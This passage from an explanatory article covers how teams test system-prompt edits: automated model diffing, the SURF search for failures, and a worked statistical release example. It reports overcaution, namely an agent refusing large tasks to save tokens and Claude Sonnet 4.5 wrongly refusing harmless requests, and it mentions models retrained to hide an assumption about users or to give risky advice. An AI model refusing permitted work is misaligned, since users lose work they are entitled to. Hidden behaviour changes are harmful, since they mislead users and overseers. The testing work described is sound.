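But softer rules also need new tests. A rule that says "always" is easy to check, while a rule about larger changes depends on what the model treats as large, so a team needs test cases near that boundary. When different models have separate prompts, a result for one no longer applies directly to another. The cut could also bring back some of the quirks that Murray and colleagues found were rarer with Anthropic's full prompts.

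The cut was itself an enormous prompt edit. Shihipar said it took many evaluations to get right but gave no scores. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that an edit improved the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence." One person is responsible for the system prompt and must approve every change. The team is also turning user complaints into tests, such as whether Claude tells people to go to sleep or stops after two of five steps to ask whether to continue.

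### Searching for differences that nobody listed

All of these suites measure only what someone thought to test. An alternative is to collect the model's answers under the old and new prompts and have another model look for differences. Researchers developed this method mainly to compare models, but it needs only two sets of answers, so it can also compare two prompts.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. A program grouped similar differences, and a model summarized each group as a claim, such as "one version uses more tables." A model judge then checked the claims on 500 prompts that were not used to find them.

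Researchers used this method to compare a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a preview version and found differences that Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. In another comparison, they found that retraining a model to give risky financial advice had also shortened its answers from an average of 496 tokens to 68. A test that checked only the model's advice would have missed the change in length.

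A second approach analyzes the text with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. It performed about as well overall but tended to find smaller details. For example, it reported more vertical bars and hyphens where the language model reported more tables.

Pope and colleagues add a stricter check. Their program sorts the prompts by topic. For each topic, one model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the versions. A second model then uses that difference to guess which version produced each of a set of new, unlabeled answers. The program keeps the proposal only if the guesses are more accurate than chance, after a correction for the number of proposals tested.

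In every run with the 36 personas, at least one proposal from an unrelated topic correctly described the persona. On average, 65% of the topics produced a correct description. Proposing and checking one difference cost about 9 cents, so checking 35 topics costs roughly $3. But a persona is easy to detect, and a softened sentence in a long prompt would probably have subtler effects.

The search's results depend on the prompts it uses. Pope and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had retrained to forget Harry Potter. The search found no reliable difference in any of 135 topics when it used prompts about personality, but it found differences in about 10 of 50 topics when the prompts asked the model to complete sentences about people and things. These differences included more incomplete and incorrect answers. A team should use prompts from its own product, and it can estimate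 the number of false alarms by searching for differences between two sets of answers generated with the unchanged system prompt.

The method can't find differences that don't appear in the answers. Kempf and colleagues tried it on a model that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. The search missed the assumption because none of the 1,000 prompts led the model to reveal it. A search of typical answers will also tend to miss rare failures.

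Murray and colleagues offer a more directed search, called SURF, for failures that a team can name but doesn't know how to trigger. The team describes the failure, such as refusing a harmless request. A model then writes hundreds of requests that combine randomly chosen features, for example a certain subject and a formal tone. A judge scores the answers, and the next round favors features from the requests that got the worst answers. In a search for wrongful refusals, all 75 of the final requests made Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuse, compared with only 1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

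Those are success rates for a search, so they don't show how often the models refuse ordinary requests. To test a prompt edit, a team should run the search with both the old and new prompts, then try all the requests found with each prompt. Searching only with the new prompt would select requests that the model happens to handle badly under that prompt, which would make the old prompt look better by comparison.

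### A worked example

Suppose a company's coding assistant gives answers that are too long, and the company adds this line to the system prompt: "Keep all messages under 100 words unless the task requires more detail." The line applies to nearly every response, so the company plans a broad test. It uses the complete prompt included in customers' requests, because other lines may already call for brevity, and it tests both of the assistant's models.

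| Test | Reason | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 200 everyday requests | Shorter answers are the purpose of the edit | The median answer gets less than 20% shorter |
| 500 programming tasks, each run four times per prompt | A similar line made Claude Code worse at programming | A clear drop in the score |
| 300 questions with false premises, each run four times per prompt | Requests for brevity made many models accept more false stories | A clear drop in the score |
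| 50 requests for long documents or large changes | Cursor's agent refused big tasks to save tokens | Repeated refusals or missing parts where the old prompt succeeded |
| 50 risky requests, such as deleting a database | A warning is easy to leave out of a short answer | Repeated loss of a warning that the old prompt produced |
| Search for differences on 1,000 real requests | The other tests cover only expected problems | A harmful difference that recurs in new answers |

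The company skips its tests of image reading and translation because it has no particular reason to expect the edit to affect either. It still includes both kinds of request in the search, so a large change could show up there. It also plans to repeat any test that fails, because with this many comparisons one may fail by chance.

Before running anything, the company decides what counts as a clear drop on the programming tasks and how large a loss it needs to rule out. Its total score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With four runs of each prompt, the standard error of the difference is

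1.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 1.06 points

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of the measured change. The edit fails if the whole interval is below zero. It passes if the interval includes zero or is above it and excludes a loss of 3 points or more. Any other result is inconclusive, and the company has to run more tests. A measured drop of 1.5 points, for example, would have an interval from −3.6 to +0.6. The drop would not be statistically significant, but the company still could not rule out a serious loss.

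The edit shortens the median answer from 240 words to 110, and the model still gives its warnings. But on one of the two models, the programming score falls from 61.2% to 58.4%. The interval for this change of −2.8 points runs from −4.9 to −0.7, so the edit fails. A second set of runs gives a similar drop, and the company doesn't release the line.

The company reads some of the failed runs and sees that the model has stopped writing down its plan between steps. It rewrites the line to limit only the final answer, then reruns all the tests. The median answer is now 125 words, and the programming score is 61.0%, a change of −0.2 points with an interval from −2.3 to +1.9. The other model and the remaining tests pass as well.

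The programming tasks are the largest expense. The first comparison took 4,000 runs for each model, and the second took 2,000 more because the company could reuse its results for the old prompt. At 3 cents a run, 6,000 runs cost $180, and at $15 a run they cost $90,000. A company that paid the higher price would probably start with a small sample and run the full set only if the sample looked suspicious or the edit seemed especially risky.

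The company then gives the new prompt to 5% of its users for a week. It has decided to stop if it can't rule out a rise of 1 percentage point in the share of sessions where a user undoes the assistant's work. In 20,000 sessions with each prompt, that share is 8.0% with the old one and 8.2% with the new one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to +0.7 points, which excludes a 1-point rise, so the company releases the line to everyone.
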